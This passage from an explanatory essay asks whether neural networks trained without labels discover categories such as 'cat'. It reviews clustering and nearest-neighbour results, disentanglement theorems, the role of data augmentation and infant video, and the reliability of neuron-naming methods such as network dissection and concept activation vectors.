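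The labels name a picture's neighbours but don't affect which pictures are its neighbours. After a shortened training run on unselected web pictures, Siméoni and colleagues' network correctly classified 80.1% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Careful selection of the training pictures raised the network's accuracy to 84.6%.

A simple classifier trained with labels on the activations of the fully trained DINOv3 scored 88.4%. Networks trained on billions of labelled pictures have reached 89.5% under slightly different conditions. The 88.4% is weaker evidence about categories formed without labels than the nearest-neighbour result, because the classifier uses labels to weight the activations, while the nearest-neighbour test uses the network's own measure of similarity unchanged.

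A comparison of single activations supports the same conclusion. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for the one number in a network's internal code that best separated cats from everything else. Given a random cat picture and a random picture of something else, the best number in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, would pick out the cat 78.0% of the time. In a similar network trained with labels, the figure was 80.7%. Labels helped much more with dogs, where the figures were 66.6% and 75.8%, but for primates the network trained without labels did slightly better. The paper concludes that training with labels makes single numbers more specific but "does not create the underlying organization". The paper used labels to find the best number, as Le and colleagues did in 2012.

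If most cats in a collection of pictures sit on sofas, a network could group the pictures by the sofa rather than the cat, so it is useful to test whether the network separates objects from their surroundings. In one test, an algorithm called TokenCut splits a picture's patches into two groups by how similar their activations are, then draws a box around the group it selects as the object. The usual score, as *Spec²R* (2026) defines it, is the percentage of pictures in which this box matches one that people have drawn. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. For example, two squares ten units wide still match if one is shifted sideways by three units (70/130 = 0.54), but not by four (60/140 = 0.43).

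DINOv3 scored between 55.1% and 69.5% on three collections of photographs. Siméoni and colleagues adjusted one of TokenCut's settings for each network they compared, presumably using the human boxes, so people had some influence on the result. But labels do not seem to be what makes networks good at this. *Spec²R* tested three networks trained with labels and improved all of them with its own correction, but none beat the original DINO from 2021, which was trained without labels. *Boosting Unsupervised Video Instance Segmentation with Automatic Quality-Guided Self-Training* (Lu, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) also outlined objects in YouTube clips without any human annotation in training, and reached an average precision of 52.6% on a standard test.

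The ability is not very robust. DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO, and *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) compares the fault in DINOv2 and DINOv3 to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. In that paper, rescaling certain patterns of activation, selected with the help of white noise, improved the boxes, whereas rescaling random patterns did not. Outlining an object also does not amount to categorizing it, since TokenCut draws the same kind of box around a cat and a teapot.

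### Clusters, and how researchers score them

A nearest-neighbour test does not determine where one group ends and another begins, which was also the difficulty with the noses. Clustering algorithms draw these boundaries, again without labels. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) trained 50 small output layers on DINOv2's activations to put neighbouring pictures in the same cluster. They merged the 50 results into a consensus and trained a final classifier on it. The method reached 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 99.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that include cats and dogs.

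"Accuracy" needs some explaining, since the clusters have numbers and no names. Even the numbers mean nothing: as Baydar and Akbas point out, the same group of pictures may be cluster 1 in one output layer and cluster 5 in another. Researchers therefore match clusters to human classes after the clustering is over. They try to pair each cluster with a different class so that as many pictures as possible end up in the right place, and report the percentage for the best pairing. Here is an invented example with 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and foxes:

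| | Cats | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Cluster 2 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Cluster 3 | 15 | 10 | 65 |

The best pairing matches cluster 1 with dogs, cluster 2 with cats and cluster 3 with foxes. That gets 85 + 75 + 65 = 225 of the 300 pictures right, or 75%. Swapping dogs and cats would lower the score to 27%.

The result is still informative even though the pairing is chosen with hindsight. Random clusters would get only a little over a third of these pictures right even with the best pairing, and almost none right with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the score measures only how well the clusters agree with human classes, and a network could form other categories. Suppose an algorithm put 50 black cats in one cluster, 50 tabbies in another, and all the dogs and foxes in the third. Each cluster would be perfectly consistent, yet the best pairing would score only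 50%.

Some researchers add a measure that needs no pairing, normalised mutual information:

NMI = I(clusters; classes) / √(H(clusters) × H(classes))

H is the uncertainty about a picture's cluster or class before looking, and I is how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the class. The result is 1 if the clusters and classes coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The example of black cats and tabbies would score about 0.65. This measure penalizes unfamiliar groupings less, but it still uses the human classes as the standard.

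Baydar and Akbas also gave their algorithm the number of classes to find, as is common in this field, and used a technique that favors using all the clusters about equally. Both choices supply some information about the answer. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on simple pictures without being given the number of classes. It scored 97.9% on one set of handwritten digits but only 64.1% on pictures of clothing.

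The most convincing result for animals comes from ecology. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) clustered wildlife camera photographs, 200 for each of 60 species of mammals and birds. They ran the photographs through DINOv3, reduced the activations to two dimensions, and used an algorithm that finds dense patches of points without being told how many there are. The clusters scored 0.943 out of 1 on a measure that is high when each cluster holds one species and each species stays in one cluster. Giving an algorithm the true number of species raised the best score only to 0.958.

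When the researchers gave each cluster a single name, that name was correct for 94.6% of the clustered pictures. An ecologist could therefore label the 12,000 pictures with about 200 decisions. Finer clusters sometimes separated males from females, or young animals from adults, although nobody had asked for these distinctions.

Before the clustering began, a detector trained on labelled pictures cropped the animals out of their backgrounds, and an ecologist checked every crop. Markoff and colleagues also tried many combinations of methods and used the known species to see which worked best. Nobody told the network or the clustering algorithm which picture belonged where, but the pictures still fell into species-like groups, which people named afterwards.

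### Are the categories in the data?

López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes* (2020), draws a philosophical conclusion from networks of a different kind. Researchers had trained them with labels only for whole scenes, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom", but found neurons that responded to particular objects, such as beds, cars and trees. Researchers also found similar neurons in networks that generate pictures, which had trained without labels on pictures of one type of scene, such as kitchens.

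López-Rubio considers whether people might have built the object categories into the networks. The networks' design does contain some human knowledge. For example, they apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear in any position. But this assumption applies equally to beds and trees. Networks with the same design develop neurons for tables when trained on pictures of kitchens and for trees when trained on pictures of parks, so the difference must come from the pictures. He concludes that many visual categories are "universal and not arbitrary", and that only the words for them are arbitrary.

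The scene labels weaken the argument somewhat. People tell bedrooms from kitchens largely by the objects in them, so training a network to reproduce their labels strongly favors detecting beds. The later results with DINOv3 support López-Rubio better than his own examples do, because that network's training didn't reward it for distinguishing between human-defined classes.

He also concedes that the link between a visual category and a concept "can only be made by a human". This seems at first to undo the argument, since one might ask in what sense the network had found the category "bed" before a person made that link.

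The two claims are compatible if they are about different things. López-Rubio defines a neuron's category as the set of pictures that push its activation above a threshold. Once someone has chosen the threshold, the network determines which pictures belong to the set, whether or not anyone looks. Deciding that the set deserves the name "bed" is a further judgement, which he reserves for people. Markoff and colleagues' clusters illustrate this division, because the groups were complete before anyone named them.

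The problem is that López-Rubio defines a "natural visual category" as a class of pictures "whose associated concept is useful for human cognitive processing", and people decide what is useful to people. The researchers kept the neurons that matched a human concept and set the others aside as uninterpretable, so the ones they kept were bound to look familiar. Selecting those neurons did not create the match, but they are a poor guide to what the other neurons respond to. López-Rubio can fairly reply that in some networks most of the neurons passed the test, which would be an odd coincidence if the groupings were arbitrary. That supports the claim that the data contain many groupings like ours, but it does not show that ours are the only ones there, or that they are special except to us.

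"Universal" is harder to defend, because a category found in one set of data may not be found in another. In French and colleagues' experiments, a category of cats that included dogs fit the reversed set of pictures as well as one that excluded dogs fit the original set. The experimenters had chosen both sets, which consisted entirely of real breeds, with a few slight alterations.

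## How much do people contribute before anyone looks at a neuron?

Training without labels still depends on choices that people make. A learner that treated all groupings as equally good would have no basis for putting two cats together and leaving a teapot out, so something has to make some similarities count more than others.

### Why every learner needs a bias

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. It implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another, if every possible property counts equally.

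A tabby, a black cat and a teapot are enough to show why. If belonging to any possible group of these objects counts as a property, there are eight properties, one for each group: the empty group, three groups of one object, three pairs, and the group of all three.

| Pair | Groups that contain both |
|---|---|
| Tabby and black cat | {tabby, black cat}, {all three} |
| Tabby and teapot | {tabby, teapot}, {all three} |
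| Black cat and teapot | {black cat, teapot}, {all three} |

Each pair shares exactly two properties. A person might describe the group {tabby, black cat} as "furry" and the group {tabby, teapot} as "either a tabby or a teapot". The second description sounds contrived, but counting shared properties gives no reason to discard it. Adding objects doesn't break the tie, because with n objects every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The tie breaks only if some properties count for more than others. If "furry" counts three times, the two cats score 4 and the other pairs still score 2.

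In machine learning, an "inductive bias" is whatever makes a learner prefer some groupings to others. The small autoencoders that processed cat and dog measurements had one, because people had picked ten measurements and the error depended only on those.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point in 1985 about plums and lawnmowers, which both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and cannot hear well. If enough properties like these count, any two things can be made to resemble each other. Some biases are still better than others, since an animal that ignores the resemblance between two tigers will probably be eaten. Watanabe's theorem shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that a person has to supply it.

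### Locatello's impossibility theorem

A more recent theorem, from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), concerns the individual numbers in a network's internal code. It assumes that a few hidden factors generate each picture, such as the size of an object and the brightness of the light. A code is "disentangled" if each factor has its own number, so that changing the light changes only one number.

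Suppose there are at least two factors, z₁ to z_d, and they are statistically independent. The theorem states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f with these two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

The simplest case has two factors that each follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let z₁ be size and z₂ be brightness, and mix them as follows:

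u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A picture with size 1 and brightness 1 gets the mixed values 1.41 and 0. Raising the brightness alone to 2 changes both mixed values, to 2.12 and 0.71. But the mixing only rotates the cloud of possible values, which is round and so looks the same afterwards. If the factors don't follow a bell curve, one can first stretch each into that shape, then rotate, then undo the stretching.

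Suppose two programs draw pictures. One takes size and brightness as its inputs. The other takes u₁ and u₂, calculates size and brightness from them, and then draws as the first program does. Both produce the same pictures equally often, so nobody can tell which program made them from unlabelled pictures alone, however many there are. A code that separates the inputs of one program mixes the inputs of the other.

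The theorem shows that no single method can separate the factors behind every possible dataset. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a method could still succeed with real photographs, because real data may have a structure that a bias can exploit. The bias has to suit both the method and the data.

The result is also more relevant to the cat neuron than to the category of cats. A rotation can destroy the match between one factor and one neuron, but it leaves all distances unchanged. Two cats with similar codes therefore still have similar codes, and a nearest-neighbour test would give the same answer as before.

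Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods separated factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which encode each picture as a probability distribution over codes instead of one exact code. The experiment covered six training objectives, six settings for each, seven collections of mostly artificial pictures and 50 random starting points. On average, the objective explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. The objective and its setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

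The team found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. Settings that worked on one collection matched or beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. Human knowledge can therefore also enter after training, when a researcher trains many networks without labels and then uses labels to choose which one to keep.

### Which assumptions restore a unique answer?

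Later proofs avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting what the hidden factors can be. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of what goes wrong without such a restriction. Suppose a measurement is high half the time and low half the time. One explanation is that cause A is present in three-quarters of cases and produces a high value two-thirds of the time, while cause B accounts for the remaining cases and always produces a low value. Another is that cause C always produces high values, cause D always produces low ones, and the two are equally common. Both explanations fit the measurements perfectly, but after a low measurement, A and B are equally likely under the first, while under the second the cause is certainly D. Choosing between the explanations therefore requires an assumption about which causes are permitted.

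Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that two main assumptions are enough for a unique answer, together with some technical conditions. ("Unique" here allows for renumbering the factors and changing the scale of each.) The first assumption is that different factors change the picture in directions at right angles to one another:

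(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for any two different factors i and j

The function f turns the factors into a picture, and ∂f/∂zᵢ lists how much each pixel changes when factor i increases slightly. In a picture of two pixels, one factor might brighten both (a change of (1, 1)), while another brightens the first and darkens the second (a change of (1, −1)). Multiplying the changes pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so these two factors pass.

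The second assumption is that every combination of factor values is possible, even when the factors are correlated. High places are usually colder, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Simon and colleagues illustrate the assumption with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its distances along the two sides or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. On a rectangular field, any position along one side can occur with any position along the other, so the assumption supports the first description. It would not do so on a round field, where a ball at the far left cannot also be at the very top.

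The team trained 720 networks to test the theory. Networks with the right-angle constraint recovered the factors much better, often almost perfectly. The others consistently failed to recover them, although they fitted the data just as well. The researchers had generated the data to meet their assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't establish that photographs of cats meet those assumptions. They describe the right-angle condition as part of what makes a concept meaningful, and defend it partly because it matches how people tell concepts apart. So people supplied the method with an idea of what concepts are like, but not with a list of concepts.

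Factors such as size vary continuously, whereas "cat" is a category. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, comes closer to categories by assuming that the hidden causes fall into several bell-shaped clusters. Some well-known earlier proofs needed an observed label for each example, such as a time or place, but Wu's doesn't. A single round cluster looks the same after a rotation, but two oval clusters of different shapes generally look different after any rotation, shift or stretch, so the alternatives that Locatello and colleagues raised no longer fit.

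Under further conditions on how the causes produce the data, Wu proves that the arrangement of clusters is unique except for a rotation, shift or stretch of the whole space. These changes keep each cluster intact, even when the individual numbers in the code don't correspond to anything. Making them correspond to something requires an extra assumption about the clusters' shapes. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of the data's distribution, which no finite collection of pictures provides.

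### Design choices and the changes a network learns to ignore

Engineers can introduce a helpful bias without intending to. The usual variational autoencoder represents each picture as a random cloud of points that can stretch only along the axes of the code. Researchers often overlook the effect of this simplification. Simon and colleagues replaced these clouds with more flexible ones and kept everything else the same. On a collection of simple three-dimensional scenes, the average score for separating the factors fell from 0.53 to 0.18 out of 1, although the original networks' scores varied widely between runs.

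Other choices are deliberate. Networks such as DINOv3 learn to give similar codes to different crops of a picture, and many methods also alter the colours, flip the picture or blur it. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse what a network learns from this. In their version, training minimises

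E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x is a picture, x̃ is the altered version, g is the network and E is the average over the training pictures. The first term is small when the two versions get similar codes. H measures how widely the codes are spread out, and subtracting it prevents the network from giving every picture the same code.

The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, the resulting code retains everything the alterations never change and discards the rest. They call the retained part "content" and the discarded part "style", and note that whoever chooses the alterations implicitly decides which is which. People pick alterations they expect to leave a picture's meaning intact, which the researchers say "arguably constitutes a form of weak supervision".

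Their experiment with computer-generated pictures shows how much depends on the choice. Each picture contained an object from one of seven classes, including a cow, a hare, a dragon and a teapot. The researchers trained networks without labels, then tested how well simple predictors could recover facts about a picture from its code. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among seven equally common classes would score about 0.14.

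| Alterations during training | Object class | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the code captured the background colour perfectly but nothing useful about the object's class. Two crops of the same picture usually share a background colour, so encoding it is an easy way to make their codes match. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut.

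The pictures came from the same collection in every row, and no network received class names. But the people who chose the alterations determined whether the network grouped pictures by object or by background. A network that learns to ignore colour is also less likely to separate ginger cats from black ones, which suits someone interested in cats but not someone interested in coat colour.

### Who chose the pictures?

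Le and colleagues regarded the selection of training pictures as a possible form of supervision. An earlier network had learned to detect faces from aligned pictures of faces, which they said required "a certain degree of supervision during dataset construction". Their own frames came from random videos, so they had not selected or aligned pictures of cats.

The people who uploaded the videos chose to film cats, tried to keep them in view and decided that the results were worth posting. Even a random sample of YouTube videos therefore reflects what people choose to film and post, rather than everything there is to see. The control experiment with faces suggests that what people film affects which neurons form.

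How cats are framed in photographs can matter as well as how often they appear. If a cat fills the middle of a photograph, two random crops will probably both contain part of it. If the cat is asleep in the corner of a large room, the crops are more likely to have the room in common, so a network trained on them is less likely to learn to encode the cat. The 2012 network did not train on crops, but it learned separate weights for every location, so it too would have benefited from cats appearing repeatedly in similar positions.

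Good framing is not essential. Coates, Karpathy and Ng found face-selective features almost without it, and DINOv3's accuracy was only a few points lower with unselected web pictures. But even these "unselected" pictures are mostly ones that somebody thought were worth taking.

### Video from infants' head cameras

Video from head-mounted cameras on young children is recorded largely without a photographer. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used about 500 hours of such video from three children, with labels only for evaluation. The networks were trained on the raw video to identify which stretch of the recordings a frame came from. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), these networks developed representations of high-level visual categories. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's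 perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings of one child between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The networks trained on video learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than those trained on the same recordings as still images.

A child's own body and interests can select what it learns from, without anyone else deciding what it should see. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that about 80% of young children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of a head camera's picture, because they tend to turn their heads towards what they are looking at. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) summarises an earlier project that collected 143 hours of head-camera video and found that children's view shifts from faces to hands as they get older.

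Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that existing methods do much worse when trained on infant video than on curated photograph collections such as ImageNet, perhaps because of blur, hidden objects and the small number of places a child visits. They designed a different training task, in which the network receives one frame and a random 10% of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. To find an object, the researchers shift a small patch of a picture and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

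The researchers trained the network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, equivalent to about three months of waking experience. In a test of outlining objects, it performed about as well as some networks trained on large numbers of human-drawn outlines, though slightly worse than SAM2, the best of them. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child had similar results on most tasks. But when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames during training, performance fell substantially, so the result depended on their design as well as the children's experience.

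These results are better evidence that networks discover objects than that they discover the category "cat". The network can group the parts of a scene that belong together without treating two cats as members of one category, and Aw and colleagues say their work leaves open how named categories develop.

It is also uncertain how closely this resembles a child's learning. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* cites Bowers (2025), who argues that differences between how networks train and how children learn undermine conclusions about human cognition. Aw and colleagues removed one such difference by training a network on a single pass through one child's recordings, in order of the child's age apart from some shuffling within periods of up to a day. The network performed about as well as before. Even if Bowers is right, the experiments are still evidence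 about whether networks need pictures composed by a photographer.

### Is a bias the same as being told the answer?

Human learners also have biases that come from outside. Evolution shaped the eye and the brain, and parents decide much of what a small child sees. Newborns get a kind of staged training, because their vision starts out blurred and poor in colour. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training networks on videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. A combined version of this training improved object recognition over standard training without labels, including when the videos came from infants' head cameras. An outside bias is not enough to show that someone else supplied a category, because by that standard no child could discover one either.

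Aw and colleagues distinguish innate mechanisms for learning from innate content. A child might inherit a tendency to group things that move together without inheriting any knowledge of cats. Aw and colleagues suggest that compact learning programs of this kind could fit into a genome more easily than a store of knowledge.

A critic can reply that engineers, unlike evolution, already know what a cat is and can keep adjusting a network until its groups match their own. The people who upload cat videos also have the concept. This is a fair objection to some experiments, and it raises the question of what the knowledge of engineers and uploaders adds to the training.

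One way to judge people's contribution is to check whether the training instructions distinguish cats from other things. Labels do, so if someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" on half of the training pictures, a classifier would learn different groups from the same pictures. The instruction to ignore crops and changes of colour applies equally to cats, cows and teapots. It makes grouping by object more likely, but the pictures determine which objects there are to group, as López-Rubio argued about beds and trees.

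Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, frames the issue as a choice between structures that networks discover and structures that people construct, and counts an emphasis on inductive bias as a sign of the second view. Culcu classed three of five machine-learning papers as treating structures as human constructs and none as treating them as features of nature that science discovers. One person's reading of five papers is weak evidence about the field. The two options are also compatible, because people's design choices can affect which structures a network learns even when those structures were already in the data.

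People can also contribute through their choice of training data, which can be more specific than a general bias without being a label. Training a network only on centred cat faces, for example, would largely determine what it could group, even without labels. Le and colleagues did not restrict their data in this way, but they did rely on cat videos that existed because other people already had the concept. Those people had not marked which frames contained a cat or where the category ended.

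## How does a neuron get the name "cat", and how reliable is the name?

A trained neuron has weights and a place in a layer, but no name. Le and colleagues started with the name "cat" and looked for a neuron to fit it. Researchers can also start with a neuron and try to find out what it responds to. They then have several ways to choose a name, and people contribute something different to each.

### Looking at what excites the neuron most

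The simplest way to name a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most, as Le and colleagues did with their top 48 faces. A person supplies the collection of inputs, then decides what the top examples have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a neuron's name can depend on the collection of text used to choose it. BERT is a language model that encodes a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had only one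 of these collections could have given the neuron a clear name with some confidence.

To find out how common this was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They did not know whether a set contained top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a single neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top examples for a random mixture of neurons | 27 of 33 |
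| Random choice | 4 of 29 |

The people seldom agreed on a pattern in the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons, and neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons besides mistakes by the annotators. BERT encodes the four collections in separate regions of its 768-dimensional space, and it encodes similar sentences close together. This is like listing the ten northernmost houses in each of four cities. The houses on each list would share a neighbourhood, but the four neighbourhoods might have nothing in common except being in the north of their cities.

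An obvious remedy is to use a more varied collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its findings partly by noting that its examples came from The Pile, a large text collection that combines many smaller ones. It also studied neurons that each help predict one particular next word, and these should behave more consistently than most neurons. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

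Image networks have the same problem. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that methods that match a network's outputs to labelled concepts gave very different explanations when the labelled pictures changed. Similarly, someone who tested the 2012 cat neuron only on pictures of farm animals would still have found a few that activated it most, and might have named it after the animal in the top picture.

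### Generating a picture that excites the neuron

Activation maximisation, the method that produced the blurry cat face of 2012, doesn't need a collection of images, because an algorithm computes a picture that strongly activates the neuron. People still choose the starting picture and any restrictions on what the algorithm may produce, and they interpret the result.

Without these restrictions, the algorithm often fills the picture with fine stripes and similar patterns that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore add restrictions that suppress these patterns, and keep the ones that make the pictures easier to understand. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this with analysing the same data in many ways until a result looks significant. The practice is reasonable for exploring a network, but it can't test whether networks learn features that people can understand,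 because researchers have adjusted the method until its results are understandable. For a proper test, they would have to fix the settings beforehand. The essay also warns against assuming that the fine patterns are irrelevant to how a network classifies real photographs.

This criticism is weaker against the 2012 picture, because its formula restricts only the overall magnitude of the pixel values, and that restriction doesn't favour cats.

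Another problem is that one neuron can produce different pictures. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reproduces three from an earlier study, all generated for the same neuron using slightly different starting points and objectives. People can make out cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them. Someone who had generated only one picture might have called the neuron a cat neuron. Freiesleben adds that people tend to look for concepts they already have, and that dreamlike, ambiguous pictures make this easy.

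### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a score. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly by outlining them. This gave them 1,197 concepts to test. People supply the list of names, the outlines and the pass mark, and an algorithm does the rest:

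1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each location. (These networks apply the same neuron all over the picture, so it produces a map of activations.)
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the outlines, and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how well the marked pixels match the outlined ones.
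5. Name the neuron after the concept with the best match, provided that its score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

M is the set of pixels where the neuron is active, and L is the set of pixels that people have outlined as the concept. The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both counts cover every picture in the collection except those with no labels of the relevant kind.

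Suppose a neuron is active on 400 pixels, cats cover 900 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The union contains 400 + 900 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, so the score is 100/1,200 = 0.083. This is twice the pass mark, so the neuron would get the name "cat" if no other concept scored higher. Yet its active region covers only 11% of the cat area, and three-quarters of its active pixels are not on cats. By comparison, the boxes that TokenCut drew around objects had to reach 0.5 to count as a match.

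The highest score among the examples that *Network Dissection* displays is 0.293, for a neuron named "train". The best "dog" neuron scored 0.216 and the best "airplane" neuron 0.172. Freiesleben finds these numbers unimpressive and objects that the paper does not justify the 0.04 threshold. Bau and colleagues had already written that a different threshold would change how many neurons get names, but not which networks have more of them. That is a good answer for comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular neuron deserves its name.

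The scores are low partly because the method counts a neuron as active at only 0.5% of locations. If cats covered 5% of the pixels, even a neuron that was active only on cats would score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1. To reach 0.04, it would need about 42% of its active pixels to be on cats, compared with 5% by chance, which is fairly strong evidence. But for something that covered only 0.5% of the pixels, a neuron could reach 0.04 with less than 8% of its active pixels on it. So the same score can be good or poor evidence for a name, depending on how much space the concept takes up.

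Bau and colleagues also asked paid raters whether the names described the regions that most activated each neuron. They tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the highest of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

In one disagreement, the algorithm named a neuron "cat" in a network trained on ImageNet, but the people who looked at it wrote "animal faces". The people could write any phrase, whereas the algorithm had to choose from a list of common English words. Similarly, an "airplane" neuron in another network was active on white ellipsoids as well as jets.

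A different experiment suggests that the names do reflect something about the neurons. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to replace the 256 activations in one layer with mixtures of them. A network could undo the rotation in its next step and give the same answers. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. If a long list of concepts and a low pass mark were enough to find a name for anything, the mixtures should have matched about as many.

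In BERT, random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons. The two studies used different kinds of network and judged meaning differently. In the BERT study, a person read ten sentences and could settle on any property they shared, while in network dissection a region counts only if it matches an existing outline. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Even a good name may stop fitting when the network is retrained. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues describe a "dog" neuron that became a "waterfall" neuron when they retrained the network to classify scenes instead of objects. They also found that the 2017 networks trained without category labels had many neurons for textures but relatively few for objects. So the method gives only limited support to the idea that such networks typically form neurons like the 2012 "cat" neuron.

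### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018. A person starts with a concept and collects examples of it. The method then produces a direction in the space of a whole layer's activations, so the concept's name applies to a combination of neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the user wants to test the concept "cat". The user's cat pictures produce activations of about (0.9, 0.5), and random pictures produce about (0.3, 0.5). A simple classifier finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is (1, 0), a direction that increases the first neuron's activation and leaves the second's unchanged. The user then checks whether moving the activations slightly in this direction raises the network's output for some class, such as "pet shop". If it does, the user concludes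 that this output is sensitive to cats.

The method doesn't limit the user to a fixed list of concepts, but the user's examples may have more than one thing in common. Freiesleben gives the example of someone who collects pictures of basketballs when nothing else in the dataset is orange. The vector might then stand for "orange", although the user has called it "basketball". The classifier also produces a vector for any two groups of pictures, however arbitrary, so the user has to check that the classifier can also separate new examples.

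### Do examples settle what the name should be?

Räz argues that all of these methods share a weakness, because each identifies a concept through a limited set of instances, and any such set fits more than one concept. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

Räz adapts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to network dissection. Choosing the best explanation from a list gives the true one only if the true one is on the list. If a neuron responds to something the researchers have not outlined, it will get either no name or the name of the nearest concept they have outlined. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, and the neuron for "animal faces" may be an example of the second.

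Räz argues that even if people look at the active regions and choose any name they like, one region can fit several descriptions, such as "aeroplane" and "shiny tube". A more accurate outline would not settle which is right, because the plane and the tube occupy the same pixels. Räz relates this to W. V. O. Quine's more general argument that evidence leaves open what a word refers to.

Räz suggests combining methods, because a name is more credible when several imperfect methods independently lead to it. Räz thinks activation maximisation and concept activation vectors are independent enough for this, because only the first depends on optimising a picture.

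Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence for a name when the methods make mistakes independently. Suppose each method wrongly labels as "cat" 20% of the neurons that detect something else. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4% of those neurons (0.2 × 0.2). If both methods mislabel the same neurons, they will agree on the wrong name for 20%.

Take again the neuron that responds to two pointed shapes above two round spots, and suppose that all the available pictures of cats show them facing the camera:

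- The pictures that most excite the neuron are of cats.
- The generated picture shows two pointed shapes above two spots, and a viewer recognises a cat.
- In network dissection, the active pixels fall on the faces of cats.
- A concept activation vector made from the cat pictures points largely towards this neuron.

All four methods would wrongly support the name "cat". They use different calculations, but in three of them the mistake comes from the same pictures, and in the fourth it comes from a viewer who is used to cats. Combining methods is a good way to catch errors specific to one method, such as an artefact of the optimisation, but it is much less useful when two properties nearly always occur together in the data.

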